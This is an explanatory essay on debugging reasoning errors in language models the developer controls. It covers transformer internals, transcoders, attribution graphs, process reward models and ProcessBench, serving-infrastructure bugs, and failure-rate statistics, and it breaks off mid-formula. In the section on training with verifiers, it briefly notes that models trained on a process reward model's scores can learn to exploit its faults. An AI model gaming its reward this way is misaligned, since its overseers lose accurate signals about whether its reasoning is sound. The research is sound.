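# Debugging reasoning failures in a language model whose internals one controls

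## How a model produces a reasoning step, and what its developer can read and change

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When a problem takes several steps, the model usually writes them out before the answer. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace or chain of thought. If a trace contains a wrong step, a developer who has the model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, can debug the failure by looking inside the computation for the cause, changing the suspected cause to test it, and trying to repair the model.

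In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with about 8 billion parameters, to evaluate 7\*((5+9)+7). The model wrote that it needed to follow the order of operations, worked out 5 + 9 = 14, and multiplied 7 by 14 to get 98. It then added the remaining 7 to get 105. The right answer is 147, because the model should have added 14 + 7 = 21 before multiplying by 7.

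The model did the operations in the wrong order, though it calculated each one correctly (7 × 14 = 98 and 98 + 7 = 105). It settled the order when it began the second step with "Multiply" instead of "Add." After the authors' repair, that step began with "Add" and the rest came out right. The model can usually solve arithmetic expressions with three operators, like this one, getting the final answer right 94.83% of the time, though the figure falls to 52.8% with ten operators.

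Asking why a model made a reasoning error can mean several things, including whether the error was due to chance. Software usually samples the next token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, so a second attempt might have succeeded. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that the model fails some problems on every attempt and solves others on another try, while some traces stay recoverable until a single step after which every continuation fails. These failures are all labeled "incorrect", but they call for different remedies.

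The question might also be about the text (which earlier tokens led to "Multiply"?), the network (which parts made that word more likely, and what were they computing?), or training (what in it made those parts behave that way?). Asking the model to explain doesn't help much. The same paper notes that instruction-tuned models often assign high confidence scores to wrong answers, and in the arithmetic example the model cites the order of operations in its trace just before breaking it.

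### How a transformer writes a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The account below follows *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024).

The model starts by looking up a vector for each token in the text so far. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each vector is a list of 4,096 numbers. It passes through 32 layers, and each layer adds its output to the vector. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues developed this view in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), using toy transformers with at most two layers. They describe the stream as a channel through which the layers communicate. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

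Two kinds of component add to the residual stream. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, reads from their residual streams according to those weights, and adds the result to the current position's stream. This is how the 14 from step one can reach the position where the model is about to write step two.

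An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a non-linear function, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are its neurons. One can think of a neuron as a pattern detector with a vector attached. The more strongly the pattern is present, the more of that vector the layer adds to the stream.

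Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, write one layer's update as:

$$\mathbf{h}^{l+1} = \mathbf{h}^{l} + \sum_{i=1}^{H} \mathbf{a}_i^{l} + \mathbf{m}^{l}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}^{l}$ is the residual stream at one token position as it enters layer $l$, $\mathbf{a}_i^{l}$ is the output of the $i$-th of the layer's $H$ attention heads, and $\mathbf{m}^{l}$ is the output of its MLP. The stream after a layer equals the stream before it plus the outputs of the layer's heads and MLP. The MLP runs after the heads, so its input includes their output. The equation leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales each block's input.

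After the last layer, the output matrix (also called the unembedding matrix) turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, the software picks a token and appends it to the text, and the whole process runs again. The software picked "Multiply" over "Add" after one such pass through 32 layers. Every later pass took "Multiply" as input along with the problem, so one wrong word can make the rest of a trace wrong.

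The additive structure has a very handy consequence for debugging. Since the final vector is a sum, the score of any token is also a sum, with one term for each head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original token vector. The model's preference for the wrong word splits up in the same way:

$$s(\text{Multiply}) - s(\text{Add}) = \sum_{c} \mathbf{c} \cdot (\mathbf{u}_{\text{Multiply}} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{Add}})$$

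where $\mathbf{c}$ runs over all those outputs and each $\mathbf{u}$ is the column of the output matrix for that word. (Strictly, this holds only if one treats the final normalisation as a fixed rescaling.) A developer can therefore rank the components by how far each one pushed towards "Multiply". The ranking is long. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the open models that Li and colleagues study, has 784 attention heads.

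This attribution is also incomplete because it counts only direct contributions. Suppose a head in layer 10 adds a misleading signal, and an MLP in layer 25 reads that signal and makes "Multiply" more likely. The attribution assigns the effect to the MLP and almost none of it to the head. To find the head's effect, the developer has to change the head's output and run the model again.

### What full access adds

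A user of a hosted model types a prompt and gets text back, sometimes with token probabilities attached. A developer with full access can do a good deal more:

- Record activations, the vectors that the model computes at each layer and token position. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, who write about investigating AI incidents, class activations among the evidence that exists only fleetingly and that operators rarely save. With the same weights and the exact same text, though, a developer can usually compute them again.
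- Change activations in the middle of a run. The usual tool is a forward hook, a small function that the programmer attaches to a layer. It runs whenever the layer produces an output, and it can hand a different output to the rest of the network. Zhao and colleagues used one for their repair.
- Edit the weights, either by further training or by altering particular matrices directly. A hook works only while it is attached, whereas an edit stays in the model for every later prompt.
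- Rerun from a saved state. The developer keeps the run up to some point, changes one thing, and lets the model produce the rest afresh. *When Failures Propagate* (2026), a study of agents that search for documents over several rounds, explains why this is better than editing a finished trace: the edited trace cannot reveal whether the agent would have passed the fault along or recovered from it.
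- Compare checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training, to find out when a fault appeared and which weights changed around that time.
- Search the training data for the examples that taught the habit, or estimate with statistical methods which examples had the most influence on a given output.

Few people can do all six. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that access is often fragmented. For example, an investigator may have the weights but not the training data. This is normal for anyone who downloads an open-weight model. They can do the first four things on the list, and can often compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version, but mostly cannot answer the question about history.

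### Features and transcoders

A recorded activation is hard to interpret because it is a list of 4,096 unlabelled numbers. Individual neurons are also hard to interpret, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that fires strongly for both Japanese city names and gene names. Elhage and colleagues reported in 2021 that they had much less success interpreting MLP layers than attention heads.

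Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction in the activations that responds to one recognisable concept or operation, such as multiplication, and it takes a separate round of training to find one. A sparse autoencoder does this by learning to rebuild an activation vector from a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. A transcoder goes one step further. It learns to reproduce what an MLP layer does to its input, again through a few active features, so it can stand in for that layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, set it up like this:

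$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{x}) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $\mathbf{x}$ is the MLP layer's input, $\mathbf{z}$ lists how active each feature is, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature's row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the pattern it detects in the input, and its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is what it adds to the output when active. Training penalises the gap between $\mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{x})$ and the real MLP output, as well as total feature activity, and a constant sets the balance between faithfulness and sparsity. The language model's own weights stay fixed during training.

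For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Zhao and colleagues trained one transcoder per layer, each with 131,072 features. They enforced sparsity by keeping only the 128 most active features at each token, about one in a thousand, and setting the others to zero. Training used 10 billion tokens of text and 32 Nvidia H200 GPUs, a minor demand for a large laboratory but a substantial one for a university group. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a cross-layer transcoder, which reads the input of one MLP layer and learns to predict contributions to the outputs of all the MLP layers downstream.

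A transcoder only approximates an MLP layer. Zhao and colleagues replace the MLP layers with transcoders and trace the computation in the modified network, so the model they examine is close to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct but not identical to it. A feature's label is someone's interpretation of the cases in which the feature is active, and "multiplication" may be too broad or too narrow. It is also unclear how much the extra training helps. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) is subtitled "Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise", and if that is right, some of these features were already present in the MLP layer as neurons.

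### Black-box, gray-box and white-box methods

Zhao and colleagues classify methods for checking a reasoning step by what they examine. Black-box methods use only the model's output, either the text or the final token probabilities. Gray-box methods also read activations, typically with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from an activation whether the step is correct. White-box methods also trace the computation between components.

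In the "Multiply" example, a developer using a black-box method might check whether the model gave the word an unusually low probability. A probe might flag the activations at that point as a kind that tends to accompany wrong steps. With a white-box method, the developer would hope to see which features contributed to the word, and what contributed to those features.

Zhao and colleagues argue that gray-box methods can detect a state that correlates with an error but cannot explain why the computation goes wrong. That seems fair for a probe on its own. But a developer can also copy an activation from a successful run into a failing one and see whether the answer changes, which gives some evidence about causes without a map of the whole computation. The boundary between gray-box methods and methods that explain the computation is therefore not sharp.

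Other authors use the same words for kinds of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines grey-box access as a limited view of a system's inner workings, while white-box access includes the weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. The paper also uses "outside-the-box" access for information about how developers built and deployed the system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" for someone who holds the deployment logs, prompts and tool records but none of the model's internals. A probe on activations is therefore a gray-box method in Zhao and colleagues' usage but requires white-box access in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's. Zhao and colleagues' usage is more convenient for debugging, because the developer already has every kind of access and needs to decide which method is worth the effort.

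### What counts as debugging

Debugging a model, in the full sense, means doing three things: localising the mechanism behind a failure, intervening on it, and certifying the result.

To localise the arithmetic error, the developer has to distinguish what produced "Multiply" from whatever else was active at the time. A strict test is to look for cases where the model multiplies too early without the candidate mechanism, and cases where the mechanism is active but the model gets the order right. If both are common, the mechanism probably accompanies the error rather than causing it.

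The intervention then has to stop the early multiplication predictably, without changing anything else. Switching off multiplication altogether would fix the second step of 7\*((5+9)+7) but break the third, where the model needs to multiply.

Certification means showing that the repaired model behaves correctly on every input in a stated domain. It is the hardest of the three to meet, because testing a sample of inputs, however large, cannot establish a claim about all of them. A developer could test every bracketed expression with three operators and the digits 0 to 9, since there are only about 1.35 million. With ten operators there are around 10<sup>20</sup>, too many to test, so the developer would need a proof about the network itself.

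## How debugging one's own model differs from training a verifier for general use

Most research on wrong reasoning steps aims only to detect them, whichever model wrote them. This is a simpler aim than debugging, which also involves finding the cause. Researchers detect wrong steps with a verifier, a model or program that judges whether an answer or a reasoning step is correct.

### Outcome verifiers and process reward models

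In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI trained verifiers to improve the performance of GPT-3 models with 6 and 175 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. They fine-tuned one model, the generator, on the training problems. They then sampled 100 of its solutions to each problem, marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the mark. At test time the generator wrote 100 solutions to a new problem, and the software returned the one with the highest verifier score. With enough training data, this helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

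Cobbe and colleagues' verifier is an outcome verifier. Only the final answer decides the label, so a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning counts as correct. The 6-billion-parameter version also did worse once it had more than 400 solutions to choose from. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label the individual steps in a GPT-4-based generator's solutions to competition problems. The labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral until they reached the first mistake. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Because labels were expensive, the team preferred to show labellers solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current verifier.

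A verifier trained on such labels is a process reward model. After the last token of each step, it predicts the probability $p_i$ that the step is correct, and the score of the whole solution is the product:

$$\text{score}(s_1, \dots, s_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

Multiplying the scores of ten steps at 0.98 each gives 0.82. If one of those steps scores 0.1 instead, the product falls to 0.08, so a single bad step is enough to give the whole solution a low score. When Lightman and colleagues used this score to choose among many sampled solutions, they got the right answer on 78.2% of their 500 test problems, and the process reward model beat their outcome verifier at every number of samples they tested.

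Step labels aren't always worth collecting, though. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) concludes that feedback on the final answer produces right answers with less labeling, while feedback on the steps helps when the reasoning itself has to be right.

Researchers have tried to label reasoning steps without human annotators. In the usual method, which *MM-PRM* (2025) describes, software samples several continuations from each partial solution and counts how many reach the right answer. If seven out of eight do, the last step in the partial solution gets a score of 0.875. This method scales well, but the score measures something slightly different from whether the step is correct.

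### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Early process reward models returned a number for each step. Many newer ones write a critique before giving a verdict. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that verifiers that generate text handle unfamiliar inputs better than those that only output a score.

*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example, with versions of 4 and 14 billion parameters. For each step, the verifier reads the problem, the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them, the step itself and the rest of the solution. It then writes four short checks: whether the step fits what came before, whether later steps support it, whether it is valid in itself and whether it serves the original problem. Reading ahead matters because models often try an approach that fails and then backtrack. Including the later steps reduced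 the share of cases in which the verifier put the first error in the wrong place from 37.6% to 15.7%.

The standard test is ProcessBench, which Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, built from 3,400 solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models. The problems run from grade school to Olympiad level. A verifier has to name the first wrong step or declare that there is none. Three experts had to agree on each solution, and the team threw out about 30% because they didn't. The score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy $a$ on faulty solutions and the accuracy $b$ on sound ones:

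$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A verifier that passes everything has $b = 100\%$ and $a = 0$, and scores zero.

| Model | How it judges | Average F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | General model, prompted for a critique | 5.1 |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | Step scores, trained on sampled continuations | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Step scores, trained on human labels | 56.5 |
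| GPT-4o | General model, prompted for a critique | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | General reasoning model, prompted for a critique | 71.5 |
| GenPRM-7B | Trained to write a critique | 74.3 |
| GPRM-14B | Trained to write a critique | 75.8 |
| o1-mini | General reasoning model, prompted for a critique | 87.9 |

Human labels seem to help a lot, although Math-Shepherd and the Qwen verifier also differ in their base models. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also supports this. On this benchmark, a verifier trained on automatically guessed step labels did very badly, and one with large-scale step supervision did best.

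OpenAI's o1-mini (last row), a general reasoning model from 2024, had no special training as a verifier but still scores well above the specialized verifiers in Zhang and colleagues' own ProcessBench table. All the general models in that table date from 2024, so the table doesn't show how a frontier model of 2026 would do, but there is little reason to expect a lower score. The main reason to use a small trained verifier is that it takes little compute to run.

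Other benchmarks classify errors in more detail or test reasoning outside mathematics. PRMBench labels each step with a type of error, grouped under simplicity, soundness and sensitivity (*Sailing by the Stars*, 2025). GPRM-14B scores 74.6 there, ahead of o1-mini at 68.8. On Agent Error Bench, which uses records of agents carrying out tasks, the same verifier finds the earliest wrong step 54% of the time. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark for logic and science, found only two open process reward models trained exclusively on reasoning outside mathematics. What counts as correct also changes with the task. In systems that look up documents, a verifier has to check both the logic of a step and whether the retrieved passages support it (*PRO-Step*, 2026).

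### What changes when the model is one's own

Zhao and colleagues, who studied the arithmetic error in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, contrast process reward modelling with their own aim of "debugging reasoning failures in a specific model to which they have full access".

Debugging one's own model requires different data from training a general verifier. A verifier can learn from labelled text, such as the solutions in PRM800K. Zhao and colleagues could not use PRM800K because another model wrote its solutions. Running Llama on that text would produce activations, but they would show how Llama processes another model's mistakes, and the developer wants to know how Llama makes its own. The team therefore generated new traces with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, labelled the steps, and kept the text, labels and computation together.

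| | Training a verifier for general use | Debugging one's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is this step right? | What in this model made the step wrong? |
| Data | Text and label | Text, label and recorded computation |
| Models covered | In principle any model that writes similar text | One model, and perhaps close relatives |
| Cost per step | Part of one forward pass, or a written critique | From a forward pass for a probe to a full attribution graph |
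| Output | A score, a verdict or a critique | A suspected cause, tested by changing it |
| Typical user | Anyone with the text: trainers, application builders, evaluators | A developer or researcher with the weights |

The process reward model of Lightman and colleagues scores every step of a solution in a single forward pass, whereas Zhao and colleagues build a separate attribution graph for each step. An attribution graph maps the estimated influence from the input tokens through features to the output token. Zhao and colleagues say their method takes orders of magnitude more computation than black-box and gray-box methods and is not a practical verifier. A team that moves from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to a different model also has to train a new set of transcoders, but it can try its old verifier on the new model's text right away.

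### Where the line blurs

Several methods match the debugging column of the table in some rows and the verifier column in others. One example is a probe trained to flag errors in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It needs the model's weights and recorded activations, and one cannot simply move it to another model, whose activations have different directions and often a different length. Its data, scope and user fit debugging, but it returns only a score for whether the step is right. It is therefore a verifier that takes activations as input instead of text, and it would still be one if it were more accurate than the probes Zhao and colleagues tried, which barely beat chance.

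A verifier can be trained on the developer's own traces, which is how the field started. Cobbe et al. and Lightman et al. each took all their training solutions from their own generator. Such a verifier may suit the developer's model better than other models, but it still only judges solutions.

Labels from sampled continuations make a verifier more dependent on the model that generates them. Suppose Llama 3.1 8B Instruct multiplies too early in 7\*((5+9)+7) and never recovers. Every continuation fails, so the step gets a score of zero. A stronger model might correct the error and reach 147 every time, which would give the same step a perfect score. The label mixes the correctness of the step with the model's chance of recovering from it, which is one reason Zheng and colleagues give for distrusting such labels on other models' solutions. The chance of recovery is useful to someone debugging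 the model, but it describes the model's behaviour and doesn't identify which component is at fault.

Verifiers that write critiques seem closest to debugging because they explain the mistake, but they cannot identify what inside the model caused it. In one ProcessBench problem, Qwen2-7B-Instruct had to find an angle between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. It correctly reduced 568° to 208°, then wrote that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is false. When asked for a critique, QwQ-32B-Preview tested the identity on 30°, found that the sign flips, and identified the paragraph containing the error. The critique would be just as accurate if a different network or a student had written the same line, so it cannot show whether, for example, Qwen2-7B-Instruct confused two identities or never learned either of them properly.

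Conversely, a developer can use a white-box method only as a detector. Zhao and colleagues reduce each attribution graph to statistics, such as its density and number of active features, and train a classifier to predict from them whether the step is wrong. A developer who stops there has a compute-intensive verifier for one model and, because the error signatures transfer poorly between tasks, for one kind of task. When set to catch 95% of wrong arithmetic steps, the classifier also flags 37% of correct ones, which was still better than any black-box or gray-box method in the comparison. The comparison didn't include a process reward model, so it remains unknown whether using the graphs detects errors better than reading the text alone.

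Zhao and colleagues began debugging when they traced a flagged step to its source. The classifier had flagged the early multiplication, and in the graph they found one very active feature in the last layer, which they associated with multiplication. When they set it to zero, the model reached 147. Debugging therefore differs from training a verifier less in the access and data required than in what the developer does with them.

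### Could a good verifier and more training make diagnosis unnecessary?

A developer might reasonably skip this debugging. If a verifier can distinguish good steps from bad ones, its scores can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored outputs more likely. The errors then become rarer without anyone having to identify the feature that caused "Multiply".

More training is often the obvious first thing to try when failures are plentiful and answers are easy to check. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gets nearly half of all ten-operator expressions wrong, and a short program can check every answer exactly. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) stresses that such a check is much better than a process reward model, which is itself a learned model, opaque and open to gaming. In this situation, training 32 transcoders to find out why the model multiplies too early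 would be a strange use of money, unless the aim is to satisfy curiosity, which is a fine reason in research.

Some even simpler fixes need no diagnosis. Cobbe and colleagues found that their GPT-3 models often miscalculated, so they trained the models to mark calculations for a calculator to complete. The calculator would not have helped with 7\*((5+9)+7), where the calculations were correct but done in the wrong order. Before choosing a fix, a developer has to know at least whether the error is in the calculations or their order, but a verifier that writes critiques can provide that information.

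The approach works poorly when failures are rare. On the grade-school problems in ProcessBench, GPRM-14B finds the error in 62.3% of the faulty solutions and passes 93.4% of the sound ones. If a model makes a certain mistake in one solution out of 1,000, and these rates carry over, the verifier would correctly flag about 6 out of 10,000 solutions and wrongly flag about 660. Training on those flags would mostly punish good reasoning. Even with a perfect verifier, the developer would have to sample about 1,000 solutions for each example of the mistake.

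Debugging can start from a single failure if the developer can reproduce it, but showing that the cause is general takes many more cases. The classifier of Zhao and colleagues depended on a dataset of 155,434 arithmetic steps, of which roughly 1,900 (1.2%) were wrong. In their Boolean logic dataset, only about 250 steps (0.2%) were wrong, and the classifier did much worse there.

Training also fails to remove mistakes that the verifier misses. If the verifier accepts a certain kind of wrong step, training rewards the model for writing it and can make such steps more common. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on the scores of a process reward model can learn to exploit its systematic faults without reasoning any better.

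Outcome rewards also miss some errors, because they reinforce any solution with a correct final answer, even if one of its steps is wrong. Among solutions with correct final answers, Zheng and colleagues found a wrong step in 3.5% on GSM8K and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, their hardest set.

Shared blind spots seem especially likely when the verifier's knowledge comes from another language model. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses no human labels and instead distils a language model's own judgments into a verifier. This saves money, but the verifier will probably miss whatever the original model misses. Testing may not reveal these blind spots. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that the test is circular if the same family of judges provides both the training reward and the final evaluation.

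Looking inside the model doesn't remove the need for someone to notice that a step is wrong. For GSM8K, Zhao and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B Instruct label the steps and manually reviewed some of them. On their synthetic tasks, the model's labels matched human labels for 84.1% of the steps, but the agreement beyond chance was only fair (a Cohen's kappa of 0.26). Once a person has spotted a mistake, though, the developer can examine that one case without needing a verifier that recognises others like it.

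Sometimes a fix must leave the rest of a model's behaviour unchanged. A company may have spent months testing the model before its customers began to rely on it. Further training with a verifier's reward typically changes many weights, and the reward covers only what the verifier scores. The model's tone, refusals or skill in other languages could shift without affecting the reward, so the company would have to test everything again.

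A developer who knows the cause of a failure can make a narrower repair, such as changing one feature when a particular condition holds. This can still cause damage, but the developer knows where to look for it, which is hard with a retrained model. After a diagnosis, the developer may also choose to retrain the model on examples that match the cause.

Training without diagnosis is therefore a sensible default when failures are common and easy to check and the model will go through a full round of testing anyway. Many failures in ordinary model development probably meet these conditions. Failures that remain after several rounds of training are less likely to, because training has already removed the ones the verifier could easily catch.

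### Letting the verifier find the step

The two kinds of work complement each other in practice. A verifier can check a very large number of traces with little compute and flag the first wrong step in each. The developer then reruns the model on the same text up to that step and looks for the cause. In the arithmetic dataset of Zhao and colleagues, tracing only the wrong steps would require about one-eightieth as many attribution graphs as tracing every step, though the developer would also want some correct steps for comparison.

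Their own project already worked this way to some extent. Before training their classifier on the graphs, the team had a language model judge each step, and on the synthetic tasks a program also checked it. They kept only the steps on which the two agreed, and cut off every trace after its first wrong step.

The verifier's accuracy limits the rest of the debugging. On the Omni-MATH problems in ProcessBench, GPRM-14B finds the faulty step in 72.5% of the faulty solutions. In the other quarter or so, the developer would either miss the failure or spend days tracing a correct step. Having a person read the flagged step first, or checking it with a program where one exists, takes far less time than a trace.

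After the repair, a verifier is useful again for checking on new problems whether the error has become rarer and whether other errors have replaced it. It is better to use a different verifier for this, preferably an exact check or a model from another family. If the same verifier both selects the failures and grades the repair, it will miss any mistake it cannot detect both times.

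## Reproducing the failure and finding the first wrong step

A developer should check that an error comes from the network before looking for its cause there. The software around a model assembles the prompt, runs the calculations on particular hardware and picks each token. A fault in any of these steps can produce an answer that looks like bad reasoning.

### Causes outside the weights

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's language model, Claude, began to complain that its answers had got worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the complaints to three bugs in the serving infrastructure. One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a much longer context window. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change to load balancing raised this to 16% in the worst hour. Another bug, a misconfiguration, sometimes gave a high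 probability to tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an English answer.

The remaining bug, which Anthropic confirmed in Claude Haiku 3.5, is the hardest to tell from a reasoning error. A fault in the compiler for Google's TPU chips sometimes made the software drop the most probable token from the candidates. If this had happened to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at the second step of 7\*((5+9)+7), when the model's first choice was "Add", the output might have been "Multiply", and nothing in the text would have shown that the network had chosen correctly. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

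Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made the tool worse, none of them to the model's weights. Engineers lowered the default reasoning effort. A caching bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so the model continued without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. A new line in the system prompt also limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from that line. Engineers found the harm when they removed lines from the prompt to measure each one's effect on a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop with the limit in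 place.

Probably the most useful check is to feed the exact tokens from the failing run, up to the error, into a slow, simple reference implementation that handles one prompt at a time at high precision. If the weights cause the error, the reference will also give "Multiply" a high probability. If it gives "Add" a much higher probability while the served model keeps producing "Multiply", the serving software is the more likely cause. The compiler bug showed up this way, since the code that failed on TPUs returned correct results on CPUs.

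Some other checks are quick:

- Print the prompt as the model receives it, after the software has applied the template. Instruction-tuned models learn from text with special markers at the start and end of each turn, and a missing or doubled marker makes the input unlike their training data.
- Count the tokens. The software may have cut off the start of the problem, or stopped the answer at a length limit. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, gave Qwen3-8B 8,192 tokens for each logic puzzle and counted truncated answers separately from wrong ones. Running out of tokens turned out to be its typical way of failing those puzzles.
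- Set the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token. If the error persists, the model prefers the wrong word. If it disappears, the wrong word was a less likely choice that sampling happened to pick.
- Send the same prompt alone and in batches of different sizes, on each type of hardware. Small differences in the probabilities are normal because of rounding, but a large change in the failure rate isn't.
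- Look at the dates. If failures became more common while the weights stayed the same, something else changed.

### From one bad answer to a test set

A single bad answer doesn't show how often the model fails. The developer can find out by sampling the same prompt $n$ times and counting the failures, but the estimate needs an interval around it. A standard choice is the Wilson interval, where $\hat{p}$ is the observed failure rate and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

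$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

If the model fails in 3 out of 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from 11% to 60%, which is almost useless. With 30 failures in 100 attempts, the interval runs from 22% to 40%, and with 300 in 1,000, from 27% to 33%. If the model never fails in 100 attempts, the true rate could still be about 3%. Comparisons need even more attempts. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 30% to 20% after a change, the developer needs about 290 attempts before the change and 290 after it.

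If one word decides the failure, as in the "Multiply" example, the developer can feed in the text up to that word and read the probability of "Multiply" directly from the model's output, without sampling. Sampling is still necessary if the model could go wrong in several places or recover later.

The next step is to vary the problem. The expression 7\*((5+9)+7) has the form a\*((b+c)+d), which gives 10,000 variants with the digits 0 to 9. If the model also multiplies too early in most of the other variants, the bracket structure is probably the cause. If it fails only with particular digits, the cause may be closer to memorised arithmetic. For word problems, the developer can change the names and quantities but keep the structure.

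Multiplying too early gives a\*(b+c)+d, which equals the right answer whenever a is 1 or d is 0. This happens in 1,900 of the 10,000 variants, so checking only the final answer would miss the error in 19% of the test set.

Attempts at the same variant tend to succeed or fail together, so a thousand attempts at ten variants are not a thousand independent pieces of evidence. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, which uses Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, accounts for this by resampling whole problems to compute its confidence intervals.

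To look for a cause in the activations, the developer will need to compare wrong predictions with correct ones at the same kind of position. In the arithmetic example, this is the last token before the verb that opens step two. Comparing a wrong second step with a correct fifth step would mostly show how second steps differ from fifth steps. Differences in length and style can also confound the comparison. In the same study, a classifier using only eleven text features, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked, could rank a wrong trace from the 8B model below a right one 77% of the time.

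The matched pair has to come from two prompts containing different expressions with the same brackets, one where the model strongly favours "Add" and one where it strongly favours "Multiply". Two samples from the same prompt won't work, because if their traces are identical up to that word, so are their activations (apart from rounding), and only the random draw differed.

### Labelling the steps

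A developer with thousands of traces can't read every step. Zhao and colleagues labelled Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's traces on two synthetic tasks, arithmetic and Boolean logic, by combining two methods that make different mistakes.

In the first method, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct judged each step. It received the original problem, the correct answer, the earlier steps and the step itself, and had to answer "correct" or "incorrect" with a brief explanation. In the second method, the team prompted the 8B model after each step to write what was left of the expression. For (3+5)\*2, it should write 8\*2 after the step 3 + 5 = 8. A program then computed the value of this expression and compared it with the value of the original. In the "Multiply" example, the second step is wrong because it leaves 98 + 7, which is 105 instead of 147.

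The program can miss an error that doesn't change the value. With 1\*((5+9)+7), multiplying too early leaves 14 + 7, which still equals 21, so the step passes. This is why the judge had to agree as well. On GSM8K, only the judge checked the steps, because a program can't always check a step written in ordinary language.

| Dataset | Who labelled the steps | Steps | Wrong | Wrong steps (approx.) |
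|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | Judge and program, which had to agree | 126,624 | 0.2% | 250 |
| Arithmetic | Judge and program, which had to agree | 155,434 | 1.2% | 1,900 |
| GSM8K | Judge | 8,737 | 6.6% | 580 |

These shares are not the model's true error rates. Zhao and colleagues generated 10,000 arithmetic expressions at each of four difficulty levels, and their reported accuracies imply about 9,250 wrong final answers. Almost every wrong answer should have a first wrong step, but the dataset has only about 1,900. The team notes that ambiguous wrong steps are more likely to drop out when both methods have to agree. If all the expressions went into the dataset, requiring agreement seems to have removed most of the errors, and the remaining ones are probably the most clear-cut. The classifier trained on these steps may therefore do worse on the more ambiguous errors that a developer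 would meet in practice.

Four of the authors also checked the judge by hand on 100 Boolean and arithmetic expressions, about 700 steps, with extra wrong steps added because they are so rare. The human labellers agreed with each other on 87.3% of the steps, not much more than the 84.1% on which they agreed with the judge. These numbers look better than they are, because people who mark nearly everything as correct will agree most of the time anyway. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

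$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

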